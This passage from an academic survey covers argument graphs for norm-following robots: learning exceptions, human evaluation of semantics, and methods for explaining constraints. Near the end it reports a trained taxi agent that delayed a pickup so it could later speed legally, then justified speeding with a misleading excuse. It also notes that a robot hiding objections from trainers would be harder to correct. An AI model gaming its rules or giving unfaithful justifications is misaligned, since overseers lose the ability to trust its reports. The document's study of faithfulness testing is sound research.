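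GroundWork also has trouble with claims that hold only under certain conditions. Norms with exceptions have this form, so a hospital would soon run into the problem. The professionals were also concerned that a ready-made structure might get in the way of their own thinking. The analyst learns what documents mean by sorting through them, and would lose some of that understanding if a model did the sorting.

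The four came from the researchers' own networks, and nobody compared their work with and without the system. The study is good for finding what such graphs leave out, but it can't show how often the omissions lead to wrong decisions.

### Learning exceptions from what people do

A designer could learn from people's behaviour instead of interpreting their words. Alcaraz does this with ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star), which is meant to supply the graphs of exceptions that π-NoCCHIO needs. ARIA starts from a table of past cases, where each row lists the facts of a situation and whether someone took a particular action.

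Suppose the table records when porters entered a ward, and the target argument is "enter". ARIA can add a built-in argument that attacks the target, which makes staying out the default. Every other argument is a recorded fact, such as "emergency = yes". If that fact attacks the built-in argument, an emergency reinstates "enter". If "strict isolation = yes" also attacked "emergency = yes", it would create an exception to the exception.

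To test a graph on a case, the program keeps only the facts that hold in it and computes the grounded extension. It predicts that the porter went in if the target is accepted. The search begins with the target alone and changes one attack at a time, looking for the graph with the lowest value of

wrong predictions + (number of attacks) / (number of possible arguments)².

The fraction is always below 1, so one fewer mistake always beats a simpler graph, and simplicity only breaks ties.

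Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on six public datasets. Both learned from 70 per cent of the cases and predicted the rest. The table gives their average accuracy over ten runs.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% |
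| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% |

ARIA averages 91.5 per cent against the baseline's 89.5, but only because the baseline did so badly on the heart disease dataset. Alcaraz doesn't explain why. Without that dataset, ARIA trails by two points. Losing two points would be reasonable in exchange for a model that people can read, but we can learn little about norms from classifying wine.

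The most relevant data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Alcaraz used 200 such decisions and reports no baseline for them. ARIA and a variant with support links both reached 98.4 per cent on the same test cases, but they produced different graphs. In one scenario, the car can spare either two people who are crossing legally or five who are crossing illegally. Both graphs lead to sparing the two. ARIA's explanation is that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same either way, whereas in the variant's graph nothing can override legality.

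Two argument graphs can fit people's behavior equally well but represent different reasons for it, and they may then support different actions in a case the data didn't cover. For example, a record of porters avoiding wet floors would not show whether they feared slipping or leaving footprints.

When a program learns exceptions from behaviour, nobody has to put them into words, and the program may find some that people follow without noticing. But it can use only the facts that someone chose to record, and it would learn a common violation as if it were an exception. If porters routinely took a short cut through the ward at night, the graph would contain "night = yes" as a reason to enter. A nurse could correct this in one sentence, which is a good reason to use data to propose exceptions and people's words to check them.

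### Whether people restore a defended argument

Even if the graph is exactly what the trainer meant, people may not evaluate it as Dung's semantics does. The semantics fully reinstates an argument once its only attacker is defeated. Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people do the same. They approached twenty people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai and gave them six sets of arguments like the one about the car battery. Participants rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) after reading A alone, after reading A and B, and after reading all three.

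The average rating fell from 5.9 to 4.0 when B appeared and rose to 5.2 when C appeared. People therefore reinstated A only partly, regaining about 60 per cent of the confidence they had lost. The researchers suggest that hearing one objection makes people think of others.

A simpler explanation is that C had not really defeated B. The researchers asked 18 other people to rate B's conclusion, and C lowered the rating only from 5.1 to 4.1, which is roughly "as false as true". Anyone who still half believes that the battery is new should have some doubt that the car will halt. Quantitative semantics also restore A's strength only partly. If all three arguments have a base score of 0.8, DF-QuAD gives A a strength of 0.8 alone, 0.16 with B, and 0.67 with B and C.

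Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues repeated the test online with 130 volunteers, 103 of whom gave complete answers. Participants rated A 5.61 on its own and 5.21 after seeing all three arguments, which replicates the original finding. In a second experiment, people saw all the arguments at once and gave A about the same rating, 5.12. In a third, people first read general rules, such as that a car halts if its battery isn't working. Their ratings were higher throughout, but their rating of A still didn't fully recover. These results count against the idea that the surprise of a new objection causes the lasting doubt. They don't rule out that many people read the attacks as mutual, in which case A was never fully safe.

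### Which semantics fits people best

When two conflicting messages each place a nurse at the nurses' desk, the robot can leave its parcel there under preferred semantics but not under grounded semantics. Researchers call this pattern floating reinstatement.

In a second experiment with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues found that floating reinstatement restored confidence as effectively as ordinary reinstatement. Cramer and Guillaume got a clearer result from 130 students in Luxembourg, using arguments whose attacks they had checked in pilot studies. Each student accepted, rejected or stayed undecided about every argument, discussed the answers in a small group, and then gave a final individual judgement. On the arguments where the two semantics differ, preferred semantics predicted 100 per cent of judgements about scientific sources and 97.5 per cent about a calculation tool, while grounded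 semantics predicted 0 and 2.5 per cent.

With news reports, the figures were 67.5 per cent for preferred semantics and 27.5 per cent for grounded. One of the reports claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and the researchers suspect that some students rejected it as implausible regardless of the other arguments. People interpret a graph using background knowledge, which an abstract semantics does not take into account.

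When three arguments attacked one another in a circle and each also attacked a fourth, both semantics left everything undecided, and each predicted only 12 per cent of the relevant judgements. A newer semantics called CF2 predicted 56 per cent. It works through the graph one loop at a time and, within each loop, uses every largest set of arguments that don't attack each other, even if the set can't defend itself. Here each set contains one of the three arguments, which defeats the fourth. This test involved only 25 students and one set of arguments.

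The ranking changed in a larger set of puzzles. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) asked 61 students to find buried treasure on an imaginary island where some islanders called others untrustworthy. Each student worked with six of twelve graphs, which contained three to eight arguments, and saw a diagram alongside the text. The students again discussed their answers before making a final judgement.

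| Semantics | Judgements predicted |
|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% |
| Grounded | 75.0% |
| Preferred | 68.4% |
| Guessing | 33% |

Grounded semantics, which had failed almost completely on the students' judgements about floating reinstatement, now did about as well as CF2. The researchers found that some students used a simple strategy that grounded semantics predicts very well, while others used a more demanding one that CF2 mostly predicts. People may well become more cautious as the graph gets harder. No single semantics fits everyone, and even the best one would mispredict about a quarter of the judgements, although these students had the attacks drawn out for them.

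### Belief, support and the arguments people use

Other experiments cast doubt on whether attacks and a yes-or-no verdict are enough to describe people's views. In 2018, Polberg and Hunter compared human reasoning with two richer kinds of framework, one that adds support links and one that adds probabilities, which can represent how strongly someone believes an argument. They concluded that both additions are needed. According to Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues, Polberg and Hunter also found that new, correct information doesn't necessarily change people's beliefs. In the ward, for example, a nurse who hears that the emergency is over may still think the robot should come in.

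*Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) summarises Rosenfeld and Kraus's research on which arguments people choose. Argumentation theory predicted people's choices poorly in three experimental settings of increasing complexity. Given part of a discussion, a machine-learning model predicted people's top three choices of argument with 76 per cent accuracy. The researchers then built an adviser that suggests arguments during a discussion, based on these predictions and each argument's relevance. People were more satisfied with it, and used more of its suggestions, than with advisers based on argumentation theory.

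Translation may explain part of that failure. In one example, a person says an SUV is the right choice and another replies that it costs too much. Rosenfeld and Kraus drew this as a one-way attack, but Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that some participants could have seen two opposite conclusions that attack each other.

The result also concerns what people say, which is not the same as what they would accept. Someone may mention the cost because it is easy to explain and leave out a stronger reason. Dung's semantics was never meant to predict which arguments people mention, but the difference matters for an agent that builds its graph from trainers' remarks, because the arguments trainers think of first may not be the ones they would find decisive on reflection.

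### When it matters how people reason

Defenders of formal semantics can reply that a semantics is a standard for how people should reason, so evidence about how they do reason can't refute it. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues compare it to probability theory, which remains the standard for reasoning about chance even though people are bad at it. They add that a standard should use concepts that come naturally to people, because otherwise nobody will be able to follow it. They also distinguish which arguments persuade people from which arguments stand. Rahwan and colleagues advise designers of persuasive agents to avoid raising an objection even when the agent can answer it, since people's confidence never fully recovers. That may be good advice for selling, but a robot that hid objections from its trainers would be harder to correct.

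The reply works when training is supposed to apply a standard that people have already accepted. The hospital's ban applies in full again when the emergency ends, even if the porters feel uneasy about it. The reply also works when a trainer is plainly inconsistent. If a trainer agrees that nobody changed the battery, and that a battery change was the only reason to think it works, the robot should not learn from a label that still treats the battery as new.

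It fails when the purpose of the feedback is to find out what people want, because their judgements are the evidence. In the balance test, the apparent stumble no longer counted under grounded semantics once someone explained that the patient was picking up her glasses. Staff who still have some doubt might want the robot to let her rest before repeating the test. If they still want this after thinking it over, a robot that ignores their preference has learned the wrong behaviour, even though its calculation was correct.

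The reply also doesn't help a designer choose between semantics. Grounded and preferred semantics are both coherent standards, but they give different results in the nurses' desk case. When nearly everyone who considers such a case accepts the floating conclusion, the designer has a good reason to program the robot to leave the parcel, unless a mistake would be serious enough to justify more caution.

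The reply also doesn't address whether the explanation was translated correctly into the graph. If the cleaner was worried about marks on the floor but the graph records a worry about slipping, applying the semantics correctly will give the consequences of something she never meant.

A designer could often find out which problem has occurred by showing the trainer the verdict and the attack that decided it. If the trainer says "I hadn't thought of that", they have learned something from the semantics, but if they say "that isn't what I meant", they have found a translation error. The hardest case is a trainer who agrees with every argument and attack but still rejects the verdict. The graph may be missing a reason that the trainer can't put into words, or the trainer may have no reason, and the designer has to decide whether the robot should follow the person or the rule.

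## Explaining why an agent kept a constraint

A trainer who accepts the verdict may still have to explain it to somebody else. Suppose the delivery robot is waiting outside the ward with a parcel, and a visitor asks why it doesn't go in. The answer that "stay out" belongs to the grounded extension would be true but useless. In *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*, Fan and Toni (2015) criticize argumentation semantics in general for identifying acceptable sets of arguments without showing why a particular argument is in one.

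### Reading an explanation off a graph

In Fan and Toni's example, an agent wants somewhere cheap and quiet to stay in London. It can choose between student accommodation, the John Howard Hotel and the Ritz, and it has these arguments:

- A: Choose the student accommodation.
- B: Why not the John Howard?
- C: Why not the Ritz?
- D: The John Howard is not quiet.
- E: Neither hotel is cheap.
- F: The Ritz is fully booked.
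- G: London has good public transport.

B and C attack A. D attacks B, F attacks C, and E attacks both B and C. The grounded extension contains everything except B and C, so it includes G, which has nothing to do with the choice.

Fan and Toni use a broad notion of defence to exclude G. X defends Y if X is Y, X attacks an attacker of Y, or X defends another argument that defends Y. An admissible set is *related admissible* if all its members defend one particular member, called the topic. An explanation of an argument is any related admissible set whose topic is that argument.

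The choice of student accommodation has five explanations. The smallest, {A, E}, is to choose it because neither hotel is cheap. {A, D, F} is longer but contains nothing unnecessary, since it rules out one hotel as noisy and the other as full, while {A, D, E, F} includes every reason.

A program can find explanations by building a tree of objections and replies. It puts the argument in question at the top and adds every attacker below it as an objection. It then gives each objection one reply, adds every attacker of that reply as a new objection, and so on. If every objection has a reply and no argument appears on both sides, the top argument and the replies together form an explanation. Fan and Toni prove that every explanation contains one built this way, so the tree with the fewest defending arguments gives the shortest explanation.

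In the ward example, the top argument is A (stay out), the only objection is B (there is an emergency), and the reply is C (the emergency is over). Nothing attacks C, so {A, C} is the only explanation. It leaves out B because an explanation contains only the defending side, so a visitor who heard it might not know what emergency C refers to. B is still in the tree, so a program that words its answer from the tree can include the objection and give a better answer, such as "Robots have to stay out of this ward. An emergency would be an exception, but the emergency is over."

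In *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, Borg and Bex (2020) start from an extension that a semantics has produced. They explain why an argument is in the extension by collecting the members that defend it, directly or indirectly. They explain why an argument is not in the extension by collecting its direct and indirect attackers that the extension does not attack.

The ward's extension is {A, C}. C explains both why the ban stands and why the exception fails. People often need the second explanation, because someone who questions a constraint usually has an exception in mind. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) studies explanations of this kind, which show why one conclusion holds rather than another. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019) applies Fan and Toni's definitions to conflicts between people and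 software agents.

### Ties and missing rankings

The two procedures differ when arguments tie. Suppose the nurse's exception merely contradicts the ban, so that each attacks the other, and nobody has ranked them, and the doctor has not yet reported. Under Fan and Toni's definition, each argument defends itself and so has an explanation. The robot could therefore justify staying out or going in, whichever it did. Borg and Bex's explanations depend on the semantics. Under grounded semantics, the robot accepts neither argument, and each one explains why the other is not accepted. This answer is more honest because the visitor learns that the reasons conflict and that nobody has settled which matters more.

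Both procedures can also omit the reason that decided the case. If a hospital ranks infection control above life, a value-based framework deletes the emergency's attack on the ban before it applies the semantics. The explanation of the ban then contains only the ban itself and omits the emergency and the ranking, which the visitor would surely want to hear about. A designer can prevent this by recording each deleted attack and the ranking that caused the deletion.

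### Comparing an action with its alternatives

An agent can also explain itself without an argument graph. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a shopping robot that can afford either a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both. It has two rules, which apply to every object o in the shop:

G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
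F (leave ∧ holding(o))

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The first rule forbids leaving with anything the robot has not bought, and the second requires it to leave with everything. The robot counts violations of each rule by object, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one. The rule against stealing has absolute priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

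When someone asks why the robot did something, the system looks for a course of action in which it would not have done so. There are four possible results:

- The question is mistaken. If someone asks why the robot bought nothing, it replies that it bought the glasses.
- There is no alternative. The robot could not have bought everything.
- There is an equally good alternative. The robot could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule.
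- The alternative is worse. The robot could have left with both things, but only by stealing one.

People can then ask what the robot would have done otherwise, which rules it would have broken, and why that would have been worse.

In the ward, the rule could be G ¬(enter ∧ ¬emergency). If the visitor asked why the robot was waiting, the robot would reply that it could have gone in, but that entering when there is no emergency is worse than delivering a parcel late. This reply explains the trade-off to the visitor, which the argument graph does not. But the reply doesn't explain how the robot knows that the emergency is over, because the system takes such facts as given. The graph includes the doctor's report, which somebody could dispute.

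Kasenberg and colleagues tested the explanations on 89 online participants, who each read five transcripts. They compared the full system with two simpler versions. One gave only brief answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The other gave all the details but barely translated the rules from logic, with phrases like "always not leave the store and holding thing". Participants rated three statements on a five-point scale.

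| Statement | Effect of the version | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | F(2, 86) = 14.26, p < .001 | 25% |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | F(2, 86) = 16.82, p < .001 | 28% |
| I trust the robot to obey norms in a principled way | F(2, 86) = 5.70, p = .005 | 12% |

The full system did better than both simpler versions on the first two statements. On trust, it did better than the badly worded version, but its lead over the brief one was not significant (p = .060), although the paper reports that hypothesis as confirmed. The two simpler versions did not differ significantly on anything, so the extra detail had no clear benefit without readable wording.

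These are modest baselines, and the participants only rated their own understanding. Asking them to predict what the robot would do in a new shop would have been a harder test.

The method also assumes a deterministic environment and an agent that behaves optimally under its rules. The system has no reply for cases where the alternative would have been better, because an optimal agent never chooses the worse option. A trained robot's policy may not be optimal, so the system would need a fifth reply saying that the robot made a mistake.

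### Explaining by exchanging arguments

The visitor may disagree with the answer and have arguments of their own. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) treats explanation as a dialogue between a machine and a person who disagree about a claim. Each has a private quantitative graph of arguments. They take turns adding an attack or a support to a shared graph, and each decides what base score to give the other's new arguments. The exchange succeeds if both reach the same stance on the claim.

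A worked example using DF-QuAD shows that the strongest argument is not always the most persuasive. The machine gives a claim a strength of 0.336 and rejects it, while the person accepts it. The person can either attack the machine's main objection with an argument of strength 0.6 or support a point they have already made with an argument of strength 0.5. The stronger reply raises the claim's strength to only 0.42 in the machine's graph, so the machine still rejects it. The weaker reply raises it to 0.546, which ends the disagreement.

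Rago and colleagues tested their method only in simulations, with another program in place of the human. Both sides received random parts of a random graph with random base scores, and the researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times. The simulated human was somewhat biased against the machine's arguments.

| Machine's behaviour | Disagreements resolved | Share of those resolved in the machine's favour |
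|---|---|---|
| Lists up to four direct reasons and hears no reply | 8.6% | 100% |
| Argues in turns, gives new arguments a base score of 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Argues in turns, gives new arguments 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Argues in turns, gives new arguments 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |

Dialogue resolved more disagreements than a list of reasons did, but mostly because the machine conceded once it factored in the other side's arguments. That may be fine for a film recommendation, but at the ward door it would let a persistent visitor argue the robot out of a constraint. The robot should be able to record an objection, pass it to someone with the authority to change the graph, and stay outside in the meantime.

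Choosing arguments for their effect on the listener is also a questionable way to explain a decision. The agents in these simulations are truthful in that they use only arguments from their own graphs, but a robot that is truthful in this sense could still give the reason visitors find most convincing first, even if a different reason determined its decision.

Some evidence from human participants suggests that follow-up questions help. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021), in *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations*, asked 170 people to choose a hotel from a recommended list. Half could click for further reasons, such as what guests had reported about the rooms. On a five-point scale, this half rated the explanations higher than the other half did (4.17 against 3.92) and trusted the system slightly more (4.05 against 3.86). The two groups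 barely differed in how well they said they understood the recommendations (4.08 against 4.02), and only 48 per cent of those who could click for further reasons did so. Whether the explanations appeared as text, a table or a bar chart made no significant overall difference.

### Graphs and text on the screen

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared graphs and text more directly in *GRAPHIONALE*. A language model built an argument map for each answer to a puzzle, and their program showed the same map either as an interactive graph or as organised text. The 204 participants worked on either verbal puzzles, such as putting seven objects in order, or visual ones, where they completed a pattern of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, read an explanation of the AI's answer, then answered again. Five of the fifteen explanations supported a wrong answer.

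The table shows the difference the graph made compared with text. The first four rows are in percentage points, and the last two are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | −14.4 | No significant difference |
| Corrected the AI when it was wrong | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | No significant difference | +18.6 |
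| Relied on the AI appropriately overall | No significant difference | −16.5 |
| Mental effort | +0.53 | +0.94 |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |

On verbal puzzles, the graph helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but they liked it less. The benefit came from the hard puzzles, where people followed wrong answers 19.9 points less often and corrected them 18.2 points more often, and it was concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking. On visual puzzles, people were more satisfied with the graph and found it more helpful, but they did worse with it. They also spent less time on each puzzle, 28.2 seconds compared with 36.7, even though they rated the graph as more demanding. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph made people feel they understood, and that they relied on this feeling instead of checking the AI's answers.

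So people's ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them judge an answer. The shopping robot and hotel studies both relied on ratings, so their results call for caution.

The visitor's question about the ward is verbal and easy, so a sentence or two can answer it. An investigator looking for a mistake among forty arguments has a task more like the hard verbal puzzles, so a graph might be worth the effort. The comparison is loose, though, because the puzzles had right answers and involved no conflicts of values.

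In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) showed 66 people a book recommendation with three explanations: a sentence, a graph, and a chart of how much each feature of the book counted towards the recommendation. The sentence led to significantly better objective understanding than the graph (p = .046), although more people ranked the graph first than either alternative.

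This is weak evidence against argument graphs. The graph linked books that had readers in common and contained no arguments. The formats also differed in content. The sentence told people that the book was similar to others they had read, and one of the three questions on objective understanding asked whether they believed this, so people shown the sentence had already read the answer to that question.

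Both studies tested how to display an explanation, which is a separate choice from how to compute one. Fan and Toni translate their sets of arguments into ordinary sentences, and Wang and colleagues' text came from an argument map. A hospital could keep one graph and give visitors a sentence from it and investigators the diagram. If a language model writes the sentence freely, it may add a reason that is not in the graph. Fixed templates like those of Kasenberg and colleagues are safer, and the evaluation by Kasenberg and colleagues suggests that people find good templates clear.

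### A justification may not be the cause

All of these methods can justify what the robot did without identifying what caused it. If the robot has merely learned to avoid slow doors, {A, C} still justifies waiting but is not a faithful explanation of it.

If the graph filters the robot's actions, the explanation gives a real cause. Even then, the filter may have made no difference, because the policy might have chosen to wait anyway. The designer can check by logging what the policy would have chosen without the filter. The robot could then tell the visitor either that the rule stopped it from entering, or that the rule forbids entry but the robot would have waited anyway.

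If the graph was used only to shape the reward, the explanation describes what the trainers were trying to teach. Alcaraz points out that learning by trial and error doesn't guarantee exactly what the system learns. An investigator who reconnects the stakeholders' avatars after an accident therefore can't tell from their arguments whether a norm influenced the agent.

### Changing a fact to test the explanation

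One way to find out is to change a fact that the explanation cites and see whether the action changes. In a simulator, the test could go like this:

1. Find a state in which the robot waits, even though going through the ward would be faster.
2. Compute the explanation. Here it cites the doctor's report that the emergency is over.
3. Remove the report, keep everything else the same, and recompute the graph, which now permits entry.
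4. Run the policy in the changed state and see whether the robot goes in.
5. Restore the report and change something that the explanation does not cite, such as the speed of the door. The robot should still wait.

The table shows how the test would tell apart two policies that behave identically in the original state.

| Change | Graph's verdict | Policy that learned the norm | Policy that learned to avoid slow doors |
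|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stay out | Waits | Waits |
| Remove the doctor's report | May go in | Goes in | Waits |
| Make the door open quickly | Stay out | Waits | Goes in |

The first step matters because lifting the ban allows the robot to enter but does not require it to. If the robot had nothing to gain from entering, it would wait whether or not the ban held, so the test could not show whether the ban was why it waited. Both kinds of change are also necessary, because a robot that never entered any ward would pass every test in which the ban still applied.

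Sometimes any one of several facts is enough to keep the constraint in force. If the emergency was also in a different ward, removing the doctor's report would not lift the ban. A tester can predict this from the graph and know to change both facts together. The same test works on a plain sentence from a language model if the sentence names the facts it relies on, but a sentence rarely specifies what should happen under every combination of changes. The graph therefore has a practical advantage even when it had no part in choosing the action.

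Passing the test in a few states doesn't prove that the policy follows the norm everywhere. In Dargasz's experiment with two bridges, the duty not to push people depended on whether someone was on a bridge, regardless of which one. But when the person who had always blocked one bridge blocked the other instead, the agent pushed people 438 times.

For agents that plan from explicit rules, people can run a similar test just by asking. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, let users add or remove rules in ordinary language, or merely suppose a change. If a user supposes that the shopping robot need not leave with everything, it replies that it would simply have left the shop. The user can then make the change permanent. The answer is trustworthy because the robot makes a new plan under the new rules, whereas a tester has to run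 a trained policy to see what it would do. (The researchers also note that a malicious user could remove a rule, and suggest making some moral rules impossible to remove.)

None of these explanation studies tested a trained policy in this way. The test would also miss some misleading explanations. Alcaraz's taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger because a late taxi is allowed to speed. If someone asked why it was speeding, it could answer that it was late. That answer would probably pass the test, since the taxi should slow down if the time were changed to the afternoon. But the answer is misleading because it omits the taxi's earlier decision to wait. Kasenberg and colleagues' method could expose the deception if someone asked why the taxi had waited, because picking up the passenger immediately would have broken no rule.
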